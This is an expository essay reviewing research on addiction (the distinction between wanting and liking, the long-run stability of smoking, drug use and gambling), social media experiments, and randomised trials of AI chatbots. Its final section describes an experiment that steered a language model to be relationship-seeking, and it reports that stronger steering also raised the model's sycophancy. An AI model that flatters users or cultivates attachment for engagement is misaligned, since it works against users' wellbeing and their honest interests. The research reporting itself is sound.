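The distinction between wanting and liking came from an unexpected experimental result. In the 1980s many neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of food and drugs. Kent Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson tested this by destroying most of the dopamine-releasing cells in rats' brains. In 1989 they reported that the rats no longer ate on their own and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips, as other rats and human babies do when they taste something sweet. They still seemed to like sugar, although they had stopped seeking it.

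In 1993, Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive, especially to cues associated with the drug, while the pleasure of the drug stays the same or declines. This sensitivity can last long after the person stops taking the drug. An addict can therefore want a drug more and more while enjoying it less, and can relapse without withdrawal symptoms.

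Cindy Wyvell and Berridge tested wanting and liking separately in 2000. They taught rats to press a lever for sugar and, in different sessions, taught them that a signal meant free sugar was coming. They then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. When the signal came on, the rats pressed the lever much harder than rats without the drug, even though pressing now produced nothing. Their lip-licking in response to sugar, a sign of liking, did not increase. In a follow-up study in 2001, rats that had received amphetamine earlier also pressed harder at the signal after the drug had worn off.

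There is also some evidence from patients with Parkinson's disease who take far more of their dopamine-raising medicine than they need. Andrew Evans and colleagues scanned such patients in 2006 and found that the drug released more dopamine in them than in other Parkinson's patients. The amount released correlated with how much they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they said they liked it.

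Either melioration or sensitised wanting can leave someone steadily using a product a lot while enjoying it little. Under melioration, the person will switch as soon as something else is more rewarding at the moment. A person with sensitised wanting may keep returning to the product after a cue, even when a better alternative is at hand. A researcher could therefore tell the two apart by improving the alternative and seeing whether use falls.

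These experiments do not show that software sensitises the wanting system. The rats received brain lesions or amphetamine, and the patients took a drug that the body turns into dopamine. Measurement is also difficult, because Robinson and Berridge use "wanting" to mean a pull that cues can trigger without the person's awareness, whereas researchers running chatbot trials ask users how much they want to keep chatting. Someone may report no particular desire for an app and still open it whenever the phone buzzes.

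## Whether smoking, drug use and gambling stay steady over years

Laboratory experiments are too short to show whether people stay at a harmful level of use for years, but records of smokers, drug users and gamblers cover decades. Of these habits, smoking is the best candidate for a stable harmful level, because many people smoke a similar number of cigarettes every day while saying they want to stop.

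### How steady smoking is

*Cigarette smoking across life from 1946 to 2018* (Wright, Kock and colleagues, 2025) combined four British studies in which people born in 1946, 1958, 1970 and around 2001 reported at intervals how much they smoked. In the three older groups, daily smoking peaked in early adulthood and then became less common. Those who continued to smoke daily also cut down as they aged, but this change was much smaller, so most of the fall in smoking within each group came from people stopping.

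Smokers born later settled at lower levels. At age 42 or 43, daily smokers born in 1946 smoked about 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 18 for those born in 1958 and 14.5 for those born in 1970. Cigarettes became much more expensive over this period, and Britain banned smoking in indoor public places. Wright and colleagues can't say how much these changes contributed, or whether smokers made up for smoking fewer cigarettes by inhaling more from each.

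Over shorter periods, individual smokers change little. In a trial described in *Changes in biomarkers of exposure and biomarkers of potential harm*, people who carried on smoking went from 18.2 cigarettes a day to 16.8 over a year. *Trends in Daily Cigarette Consumption Among Smokers* reports that the average in England fell from 13.6 a day in 2008 to 10.6 in late 2019, then stayed flat until 2023. But the survey questioned different people each time, so it didn't track whether individuals kept to the same level.

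A better test is whether smokers return to their old level after something moves them away from it. *Using a quitline plus low-cost nicotine replacement therapy to help disadvantaged smokers* provides a rough version of this test. Participants smoked about 25 cigarettes a day at the start. Those in the nicotine replacement group who still smoked had 14.5 a day at three months and 17.6 at 12 months, so about 30% of the drop had reversed. This fits a slow return to the old level, although the people still smoking at 12 months were not exactly the same as those at three months. Participants had also sought help to quit, which may have kept their smoking down.

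### How smokers keep their nicotine intake level

Smokers may regulate their nicotine intake more closely than the number of cigarettes they smoke. Titration means adjusting how one smokes to keep nicotine intake near its usual level. Researchers could study it with light cigarettes, whose ventilated filters reduce the nicotine that a testing machine measures, although the tobacco contains a normal amount. Smokers can get more of that nicotine by taking larger puffs, covering the ventilation holes or smoking more cigarettes.

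*Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake* compared Japanese men who smoked different brands. One group smoked cigarettes with a labelled nicotine yield of 0.1 mg, and another smoked cigarettes averaging 1.1 mg. If both groups had smoked in the same way, the first would have taken in one eleventh as much nicotine as the second. But the first group's urine contained 53% as much cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, so they had made up roughly half the difference. However, the men chose their own brands, and those who wanted less nicotine may have chosen the lighter ones.

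Studies of people who switch brands give similar figures. *Comparative risk assessment of tobacco smoke constituents using the margin of exposure* cites an estimate by Heather Ashton and colleagues that smokers compensate for about two thirds of the difference in strength. Smokers drew less from stronger cigarettes and more from weaker ones, as we would expect if their nicotine intake stayed stable, although the adjustment was incomplete.

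Counting cigarettes can miss changes in how intensively people smoke each one. Cunningham, Sommarström and colleagues (2014) review the research on switching cigarettes in *Longitudinal study of long-term smoking behaviour by biomarker-supported determination of exposure*. They work for British American Tobacco, which has an interest in the results. In one American study they describe, nearly 17,000 men moved to cigarettes with lower tar and nicotine yields. About a third then smoked more cigarettes a day, and about a third smoked fewer. In another study, of 203 smokers, those who moved to lower-nicotine brands smoked 6.6 fewer cigarettes a day, but the amount of cotinine in their blood per cigarette hardly changed, apparently because they smoked each one more intensively.

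Titration, in which smokers adjust their smoking to keep their nicotine dose steady, fails when the tobacco itself contains very little nicotine. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* describes a trial that randomly assigned smokers to different cigarettes for six weeks. Those given the least nicotine ended up smoking 25–40% fewer cigarettes than those given normal amounts. If smokers had been aiming only for a fixed dose, they would have smoked more. Nicotine seems both to lead smokers to maintain a particular dose and to keep them wanting cigarettes at all.

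Hanan Frenk and Reuven Dar argue that nicotine isn't addictive in the way heroin is, because smokers don't quickly increase their dose. But we should expect no increase if use has settled. The lack of escalation is evidence against the idea that addiction must always grow, and leaves open whether people can be stuck at a constant level.

### How many people stop using drugs

Most people who become dependent on a drug eventually recover, but how long this takes varies greatly. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated recovery rates from interviews with a representative sample of about 43,000 American adults in *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (2010). Heyman reanalysed their data in *Quitting Drugs* (2013).

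The interviewers asked about seven symptoms, such as tolerance, withdrawal and failed attempts to stop. Someone with at least three in the same year counted as dependent. Remission meant having fewer than three symptoms for at least a year, so a person in remission may still use the drug.

| Drug | Remitted within 10 years | Years until half had remitted | Lifetime chance of remission |
|---|---|---|---|
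| Nicotine | 20% | 30 | 83.7% |
| Alcohol | 40% | 16 | 90.6% |
| Cannabis | 69% | 6 | 97.2% |
| Cocaine | 79% | 4 | 99.2% |

Heyman found that a simple formula fits these data. The share of people who have remitted $Y$ years after becoming dependent is approximately

$$A(1-e^{-rY}),$$

where $A$ is the share who will ever remit and $r$ is the yearly rate at which those people do so. For cocaine, $A$ is 0.98 and $r$ is 0.17, which gives 80% after ten years, close to the observed 79%. For cigarettes, $r$ is only about 0.024 if everyone eventually remits.

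The formula implies that the chance of stopping in a given year hardly depends on how long someone has been dependent. Heyman points out that no theory of addiction predicts this. It may make sense if a habit reaches its full strength within a few years. Further years of use would then not make stopping harder, and people would stop when something else in their lives changed.

Heyman also argues that the constant yearly rate of stopping is evidence against there being two kinds of addict, one able to stop and the other not. If there were, the rate would fall as those able to stop did so. A constant yearly chance of stopping still leaves a few people dependent for a very long time, such as the 5% of those dependent on cocaine who remain so for at least 23 years.

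*Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013) describes addiction as "semi-stable". A smoker may return to the same daily level after every small disturbance for 30 years and then quit. Evidence that a harmful level is stable therefore doesn't show that it is permanent.

### Whether the surveys miss the worst cases

In *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) object that some people who appear to recover may never have been clearly addicted. They cite a study that asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. Because the question covered their whole lives, anyone who truly qualified the first time should have qualified again. Among those who qualified the first time, 90% of women and 95% of men recruited from treatment units did so again, compared with only about 30% of women and 65% of men in a community sample.

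This inconsistency could bias remission rates in either direction. If the interviews wrongly label heavy drinkers as dependent, the rates will be too high, because these people easily appear to recover. But former addicts who forget their old symptoms aren't counted as recoveries, which makes the rates too low.

Heilig and colleagues also object that the analysis leaves out opioids. In studies that followed people with opioid addiction for 10 to 30 years, fewer than 30% of those still alive had achieved stable abstinence. The death rate among people with opioid addiction was about 15 times that of the general population, so a survey of survivors would miss many of the worst outcomes.

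Household surveys also miss people in prison, who have high rates of drug use. Heyman calculates that if the surveys missed one addict for every four they counted, and none of the missing people had recovered, a remission rate of 80% would fall to 64%. For the true rate to be 20%, the surveys would have to have missed three addicts for every one they counted, again with no recoveries. He considers this implausible because it would mean almost 20 million more current addicts in the United States.

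To address whether people remember and report their drug use accurately, Heyman cites follow-ups of soldiers who had been addicted to opiates in Vietnam. The share in remission was 95% after one year, 88% after three and 96% after 24, and researchers checked the men's answers against urine or hair tests. In the last follow-up, 6% of the veterans in the study said they had recently used opiates and hair tests detected opiates in 4.5%, so on average the men were not hiding their use.

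Heyman's reply makes it very unlikely that people missing from the data explain the high remission rates, but it doesn't settle how many of those who recovered had been severely addicted. Heilig and colleagues accept that most people who meet the current criteria don't have a chronic, relapsing course. The disagreement is mainly about a severe minority, who could stay at a harmful level of use for decades even if most other users don't.

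### Gamblers move in and out of trouble

Gambling is a closer comparison with software because it involves no drug. *Disordered gambling in a longitudinal birth cohort* followed people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, and assessed them at ages 21, 32 and 45 for problems such as chasing losses and hiding their gambling. Of those who had a gambling disorder at any of these ages, 78.4% had it at only one, and about 3% had it at all three. The disorder became less common with age, but 29% of the cases at 45 were new.

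These assessments were over a decade apart, so someone could have recovered and relapsed in between. *Economic Recession Affects Gambling Participation But Not Problematic Gambling* covers a shorter gap, from 2007 to 2011. Close to 90% of gamblers without problems were in the same group three and a half years later, compared with fewer than 30% of low-risk and problem gamblers. More people improved than got worse, as in most earlier studies.

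Some of this movement may come from errors in the questionnaires. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 gamblers have a lasting problem, and a questionnaire identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. It then flags about 47 people, of whom only 18 have the problem. If nobody changes and the errors are independent, a second round will flag only about 17 of those 47 again, so nearly two thirds will seem to have recovered.

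Estimates for video games vary even more. *A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* cites one study in which 84% of people with a gaming disorder still had it two years later, and another in which fewer than 1% did. Differences in definitions and questionnaires probably contribute to this gap, since gamers themselves probably don't differ that much between studies.

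Gambling records therefore give little support to the idea that most people with a gambling problem continue to have one for years. The records are also a poor guide to how much people gamble, because someone might bet the same amount every week for ten years but qualify as a problem gambler only during the two years when they are short of money.

### What prices reveal about habit

If smoking is partly a habit, a permanent price rise should reduce it a little at first and more later, as the habit stock falls. Gary Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy estimated from American cigarette sales that a permanent 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. The long-run effect is about 1.9 times the short-run effect, compared with 2.5 times in the earlier example of habit and temptation. The model predicts a limited increase like this when a habit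 settles at a new level.

The usual test of rational addiction also asks whether people look ahead. Someone who expects to smoke less next year has a reason to smoke less now, because today's habit will be less useful to them. In simplified form, the test estimates

$$c_t = \theta c_{t-1} + \beta\theta c_{t+1} - \phi p_t,$$

where $c_t$ is consumption in year $t$, $p_t$ is the price, $\theta$ is the strength of the habit, $\beta$ is the weight people put on next year, and $\phi$ is how strongly they respond to the current price. If $\theta$ is positive and $\beta$ is plausible, economists take this as evidence of rational addiction.

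In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), Auld and Grootendorst applied this test to total consumption of several ordinary foods and found apparent addiction to milk, eggs and oranges. They then ran it on simulated data and found that it tends to indicate addiction whenever consumption in one year closely resembles consumption in the next. A country's milk consumption changes slowly because its diet and the number of children change slowly, so last year's and next year's figures both predict this year's, even without any craving. The test can also go wrong if demand has even a small influence on prices.

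This criticism also applies to the long-run estimate for cigarettes, which comes from the same kind of equation. Other evidence still supports the view that smoking is a habit, but the criticism means we can't tell from steady or slowly changing totals why people keep using a product. An app's total hours of use could likewise look like a sign of addiction simply because they change slowly.

### Which features software shares

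Withdrawal gives people a reason to keep using a drug at regular intervals. In a 1940 experiment that Heilig and colleagues describe, chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine, but chose morphine when they were in withdrawal. Withdrawal can't fully explain lasting use, because most of the soldiers addicted in Vietnam stopped after coming home. People may feel restless without their phones, but software has no equivalent of nicotine leaving the blood, and there is no known dose of scrolling that people need to keep constant. This is a reason to expect daily software use to be less steady than daily smoking.

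Heyman argues that people stay dependent on legal drugs longer because those drugs are easier to get. He notes that differences in how pleasurable drugs are don't explain the pattern. Rats take cocaine much more readily than nicotine, for example, yet people stay dependent on cigarettes far longer than on cocaine. He also cites evidence that when alcohol became much more expensive in Canada during Prohibition, cases of liver cirrhosis fell by about a third, which suggests that even alcoholics drank less.

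But cigarettes also differ from cocaine in that people can smoke without becoming intoxicated, and much of the damage appears decades later, so smokers face less immediate pressure to stop. Feeds and chatbots share these features and are even easier to reach, since a user can open them at work or in bed, often for free, without going to a shop. If these features explain why smoking lasts, heavy use of software could also last for years, despite the lack of withdrawal.

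A person's alternatives to drug use also matter. In one American survey that Heyman cites, 24% of people with a current drug problem were married and 61% were single. Marriage may help people stop, but drug problems may also prevent or end marriages. Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* describes a treatment that combined cash for staying off cocaine with education about the drug. Patients who received it stayed abstinent for longer than those in a 12-step programme.

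A lack of alternatives depends mostly on the user's circumstances, so one person could overuse an app for years while another overuses it for a month. The product can also cause this lack if heavy use damages the alternatives, as when a companion chatbot takes up the evenings someone used to spend with friends. Those users would be the most likely to remain at a harmful level, because stopping would no longer give them back what they had before.

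## Field experiments on social media use

By paying randomly chosen people to use phone apps less for a few weeks, researchers can test what happens when people are moved away from their usual level of use. Most long-run records of smoking and gambling can't show the effect of such a change. The most complete experiment of this kind, by Allcott and colleagues, ran in the United States from March to July 2020.

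### Payments and limits

The researchers recruited adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't mention phone use, and the final sample had 1,933 people. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. At the start, the average participant used their phone for 333 minutes a day, including 153 minutes on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers count all 153 minutes as social media use, although people also use browsers for shopping and reading the news.

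A random quarter of the participants were offered $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use of these apps over three weeks, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 for each hour they gave up. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, so more than a third of their time on these apps was worth less to them than $2.50 an hour. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

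Participants learned of the payment offer three weeks before it began. According to the researchers' model, a person who took full account of their own habits would have cut their use of the apps by 16 minutes a day while waiting, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut theirs by about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the wait. Yet they had closely forecast how much the payments would reduce their use (52 minutes a day, against an actual 56), and they expected some of the reduction to last.

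Separately, a randomly chosen 60% of participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on any app on their phone. When they reached a limit, the app closed. Depending on their version of the tool, they could get more time immediately, after a wait of 2 to 20 minutes, or not until the next day. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 89% at some point set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. Use of the six kinds of app fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

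On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three more weeks. Their willingness to pay to restrict their own use is good evidence of overuse. But demand may be weaker in ordinary life. The surveys walked participants through setting limits that matched the use they had called ideal, and only about 5% of the people who answered the first survey were already using an app to limit their phone use.

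The participants who got neither payments nor limits used the apps at a fairly steady level throughout. Before each three-week period, the researchers told them how much they had been using the apps and asked them to predict their use, with a small reward for accuracy. They used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they predicted, an error of 4%. They underestimated their use in every survey, which suggests that people slightly underestimate temptation but mostly anticipate it.

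### Whether use returns to its old level

These results provide values for the two numbers in the earlier model of habit and temptation. The share of the habit stock that survives from one three-week period to the next, $r$, is 0.299, and each minute of stock adds $L = 1.15$ minutes of daily use. The distance from the steady state therefore changes each period by a factor of

$$r(1+L) = 0.299 \times 2.15 \approx 0.64.$$

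This value is below 1, so use is stable. About 36% of any remaining gap closes every three weeks, so half of it closes in just under five weeks. If the participants who had received payments had continued on this path, their use would have been about 8 minutes below the comparison group's in the next three-week period, 5 minutes below in the second, and 3 minutes below in the third.

The evidence for stability is weaker than the equation suggests. The factor of 0.64 is the gap in the last three weeks divided by the gap in the three weeks before, or roughly 12 minutes divided by 19. Use counts as stable in this model because the gap shrank once, but the gap might later have stopped shrinking at 8 minutes because some people had changed for good. The researchers also only reduced people's use, so they didn't test whether people who start using an app more will later come back down.

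Allcott and colleagues mention two ways an effect could last without habit in the sense of craving. People may have learned to spend their time differently and then gradually forgotten, or their online friendships may have lapsed while they were away and taken time to revive.

The experiment also did not establish that participants' use was steady at the start. To work out how much each person would use the apps without temptation, the researchers needed to know the apps' underlying appeal to that person. They couldn't observe this, so they assumed that everyone's use in the first three weeks was already at its steady level and calculated the appeal from that.

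The timing makes this assumption doubtful. Those three weeks were in April and May 2020, when 88% of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. If a habit takes nearly five weeks to close half the gap to a new level, it would still have been adjusting to the lockdowns that began in March. The comparison group's steady use in the following months supports the assumption, but growing habits may have offset a fall in use as people began to go out again.

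### How much of the use is overuse

In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues take this as the immediate effect of temptation. With their estimates, the model's formula for the long-run effect gives

$$\frac{24.3}{1 - \dfrac{1.15 \times 0.299}{1 - 0.299}} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day}.$$

Without self-control problems, the average participant would eventually use these apps for 105 minutes a day instead of 153. The estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use comes from this difference.

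Only half of the 48 minutes comes directly from the limits, and the rest comes from the model's multiplier for habit. The same equations predict that the effect of the limits would grow from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to 33, 38 and 41 in the next three periods. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week.

Besides fading motivation, another explanation Allcott and colleagues suggest is that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. If so, the multiplier estimated from payments doesn't apply to limits, and self-control problems could account for a share of use closer to 16%, the amount by which the limits reduced it.

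The estimate may also be too low, because the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but participants often gave themselves extra time. If they had kept strictly to their limits, they would have cut about 53 minutes a day from their earlier phone use. Other ways of estimating temptation from the same experiment mostly give higher figures. The experiment therefore shows that many people overuse these apps, but the amount of overuse remains very uncertain.

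The average also describes few individuals well. In a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems add more than an hour of use a day for about a third of participants.

### Whether people are better off using less

After three weeks of paid reductions, participants scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a well-being index, enough to move the median person to about the 54th percentile. The limits raised well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, which was too little to distinguish from chance. People mainly reported better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

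The gain from the payments was 25–40% as large as the gain from psychological treatments such as self-help therapy and group training, according to the brief, which is a respectable result for three weeks of reduced phone use. On a broader index that also included questions about compulsive use, the benefits were two to three times larger among the people overuse would be expected to harm most: those who most wanted to cut down or who had the most symptoms of addiction.

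Allcott and colleagues also estimate the loss in money. In their model, temptation makes an hour on these apps seem $1.09 more valuable than it is. Some of the extra time is almost worth having and costs the person next to nothing, while the least worthwhile part costs them the full $1.09 an hour. On average, each extra hour costs half that amount. For 24.3 minutes a day, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{24.3}{60} \times \$1.09 \approx \$0.22 \text{ a day},$$

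or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants would give up for the limits. Across 254 million American users it comes to $20.3 billion a year, or about $80 each. The brief sets this against estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

The calculation leaves out any slow effect of past use on the rest of a person's life. After a year of lower use, someone might have more peace of mind, or might regret losing touch with friends and family. The researchers could not measure this effect and don't know whether it is good or bad. The effect matters a great deal here because any harm from a level of use that lasts for years comes mostly from effects that accumulate.

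### Giving up Facebook or Instagram

In deactivation experiments, randomly chosen users give up a product for a time. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and with family and friends, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. After the payments stopped, they still used Facebook much less than people who had not given it up.

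*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger study, conducted with researchers at Meta before the 2020 presidential election. Meta owns both platforms but could not block publication. The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. The comparison measures the effect of five additional weeks off the platform.

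People who gave up Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who gave up Instagram improved by 0.041. Either change would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Seven earlier experiments, most of them small, had found an average gain of 0.11 standard deviations.

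People mostly replaced one app with another. Giving up Facebook reduced its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, and giving up Instagram had no clear effect on the total. This substitution may be one reason the gains are so small. The experiment mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps, and provides little evidence about what would happen if people spent the time away from their phones.

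Giving up Facebook helped users aged 35 and over more than younger ones, while giving up Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences are tentative. Heavier users did not clearly benefit more than lighter users on either platform, as they should have if long hours themselves caused the harm. But hours are a poor measure of overuse, and the study didn't measure how much of that time users would have chosen in advance to spend.

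These trials can't show what happens when everyone stops at once. Someone who leaves Instagram while their friends stay may miss party invitations posted there, and so may feel worse than if the whole group had left.

### Users who stay because others do

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this difference with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much users would need if all other participating students at their university had also received offers to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether users would want all participating students, including themselves, to be off the platform, and how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for that to happen. Students knew their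 answers could affect real payments.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Suppose we score a campus without TikTok as zero. When everyone uses it, the average user is at −24. If that user leaves alone, they lose another 55, which puts them at −79. Everyone is therefore better off staying while the others do, even though the average user would prefer that nobody used it.

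This steady state persists because other people keep using the app. It doesn't depend on craving or weak willpower, and Bursztyn and colleagues point out that it can trap fully rational people. A student who takes a month off comes back to a campus where everyone still uses the app, so the reason for using it hasn't changed. A screen-time cap would not help either, because the student would choose to use the app even when planning calmly ahead. The student is worse off than if the product did not exist, but this is not overuse by the definition used here, because using the app is the student's best choice given what others do.

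A group can escape a harmful level of use if its members change their behaviour together. Allcott and colleagues describe an American campaign, Wait Until 8th, in which parents pledge not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same school year have signed it.

Such an escape might not last on a campus. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that the first people to join a platform are usually those who enjoy it, and that each new user makes it more uncomfortable to stay off. If the 40% of TikTok users who would not pay to remove it started using it again, some of the others might follow. A shared break would then need some way to keep people from returning.

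Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished were gone. Bursztyn and colleagues report that 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users named it as their main reason. Non-users were even keener to remove the platforms: 83% would pay to remove TikTok from their campus for four weeks, and 56% would pay to remove Instagram.

The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check that students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies. Students still valued the apps after taking everyone's use into account, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

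The exact figures call for caution, partly because only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The researchers had also promised to run a campus-wide deactivation only if they could recruit two thirds of students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubts about whether the deactivation would happen probably made the results less negative.

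When the researchers asked users whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. These answers are hard to reconcile with the payments, because more users would pay to remove TikTok than Instagram. Four weeks without an app is different from never having it, and some students may have found the payment questions confusing despite the researchers' checks. The experiment is better evidence that many users are trapped than it is for any particular percentage.

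The results also cast doubt on the large benefits that economists attribute to social media. Those estimates usually come from asking people how much they would need to be paid to leave while others stay. Part of that sum compensates them for being left out, which would not happen if the platform did not exist.

The two problems can also make each other worse. A student who scrolls longer than planned also posts and replies more, so their friends miss more by staying away. Allcott and colleagues note that their model omits this effect, so self-control problems could raise total use by more than they estimate.

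### Experiments on feeds and short video

The payment experiment took place several years ago, before short videos filled most feeds. Its participants were all adults, with an average age of 34, and the main effects were similar among those under 30. All participants kept the feeds the platforms gave them, so the experiment can't show how much of their overuse came from engagement optimisation and how much they would have had with any feed.

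Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, isolated the effect of ranking by randomly assigning active American users of X to one of two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. One feed was ranked by the company's algorithm, and the other showed posts in chronological order. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University, where Gauthier works. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement. This agrees with the experiments of 2020, in which people used Facebook and Instagram less when they got a mostly chronological feed.

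Neither result shows that the additional use was overuse. The experiment on X was mainly about political opinions, and people would also use the platform more if the feed were simply better. To distinguish overuse from the appeal of a better feed, an experiment would have to assign feeds at random and also offer limits like those in the payment experiment. If people with the ranked feed set tighter limits than the others and paid more for them, this would suggest that ranking adds temptation and not just interest.

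Short videos may increase the total time people spend on their phones. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep*, a study of people who started using TikTok, found that heavy users' total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, or about half an hour a day. Their time on games and other social media fell, but by less than the time they spent on TikTok. The increase was largest late at night, and they went to bed later. Light users showed no such changes.

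This study did not assign TikTok at random. It also grouped people by how much they used the app after installing it, and those who became heavy users may have had more free time just then or already been sleeping badly. The half hour is therefore better read as a description of heavy users than as the effect TikTok would have on anyone who installed it.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) reports an experiment on another short-video platform with a campaign of sleep reminders meant to get people to stop watching late at night. The campaign instead raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo's explanation is that the campaign showed users content the algorithm would not normally have shown them, and because they liked it, the algorithm learned to show them more.

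This makes every experiment that temporarily changes people's use harder to interpret. When the effect of a payment outlasts the payment, the cause may be a change in a feed that learns from its users, as well as the change in habits that researchers usually infer. Someone who hardly opens an app for three weeks gives it little new information about what they like, and may return to a feed that suits them less well. This could explain part of the 19-minute gap after the payments ended, but researchers can't distinguish it from a weaker habit using screen-time logs.

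*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers paid one group of users to turn off personalised recommendations for four weeks and another to stop using the app for the same period. The first group used Douyin significantly less afterwards than people who had changed nothing. The first group also reported working or studying more efficiently, and had a lower opinion of the app.

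People who had stopped using Douyin for four weeks showed no significant change in their use afterwards. That is a long break, so this looks more like a return to a stable level than anything in the Facebook trials, where use stayed lower after the break. A small lasting change could still have gone undetected. A month with a duller feed may have taught people something about the app that a month without it did not, or the recommendations may have needed time to recover after people turned personalisation back on.

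The group that gave up Douyin also reported worse mental health, whereas people who gave up Facebook or Instagram felt slightly better. Some people in the Douyin group may have lost an easy way to relax without finding another. The group's return to Douyin is evidence that use can be stable, but if they felt worse without the app, their return is not evidence that the level they returned to was harmful.

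## Randomised trials with AI chatbots

Researchers in the social media experiments mostly took a product away from people who already used it, whereas in most chatbot trials they give people a chatbot and tell them how often to talk to it. These trials show how regular use affects people's feelings and friendships, but the instructions largely determine how much people use the chatbot.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

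The largest of these trials tested how people respond to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) call a model relationship-seeking if it jokes, claims to have feelings or life experience, and acts as if it wants to get closer to the user.

The researchers controlled this behaviour by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer before it predicts the next word. The researchers used language models to write about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant. From these they trained a further list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes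 distant ones more likely. If $a$ stands for the activations and $v$ for the steering vector, the steered model uses

$$a + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The trial used five strengths, from −1 (the coldest) to 1 (the warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download and modify.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them during a conversation. In one test, when simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

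Increasing the steering strength also raised the model's average score on sycophancy tests, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5 (the trial used a slightly narrower range of strengths). Some of the trial's results may therefore come from flattery rather than friendliness.

The 2,028 participants, all British adults, agreed to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five strengths. They also randomised whether the person discussed personal matters or British government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Most results compare the two warm versions (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

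### Enjoyment fades but attachment does not

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. They rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. If both trends stayed linear, the cold versions would catch up after about 12 more sessions. Participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

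At these rates, the warm versions lead by an average of about 10 points in the first week and 5 in the fourth, so a company that compared the versions for only a week would overestimate the appeal of warmth.

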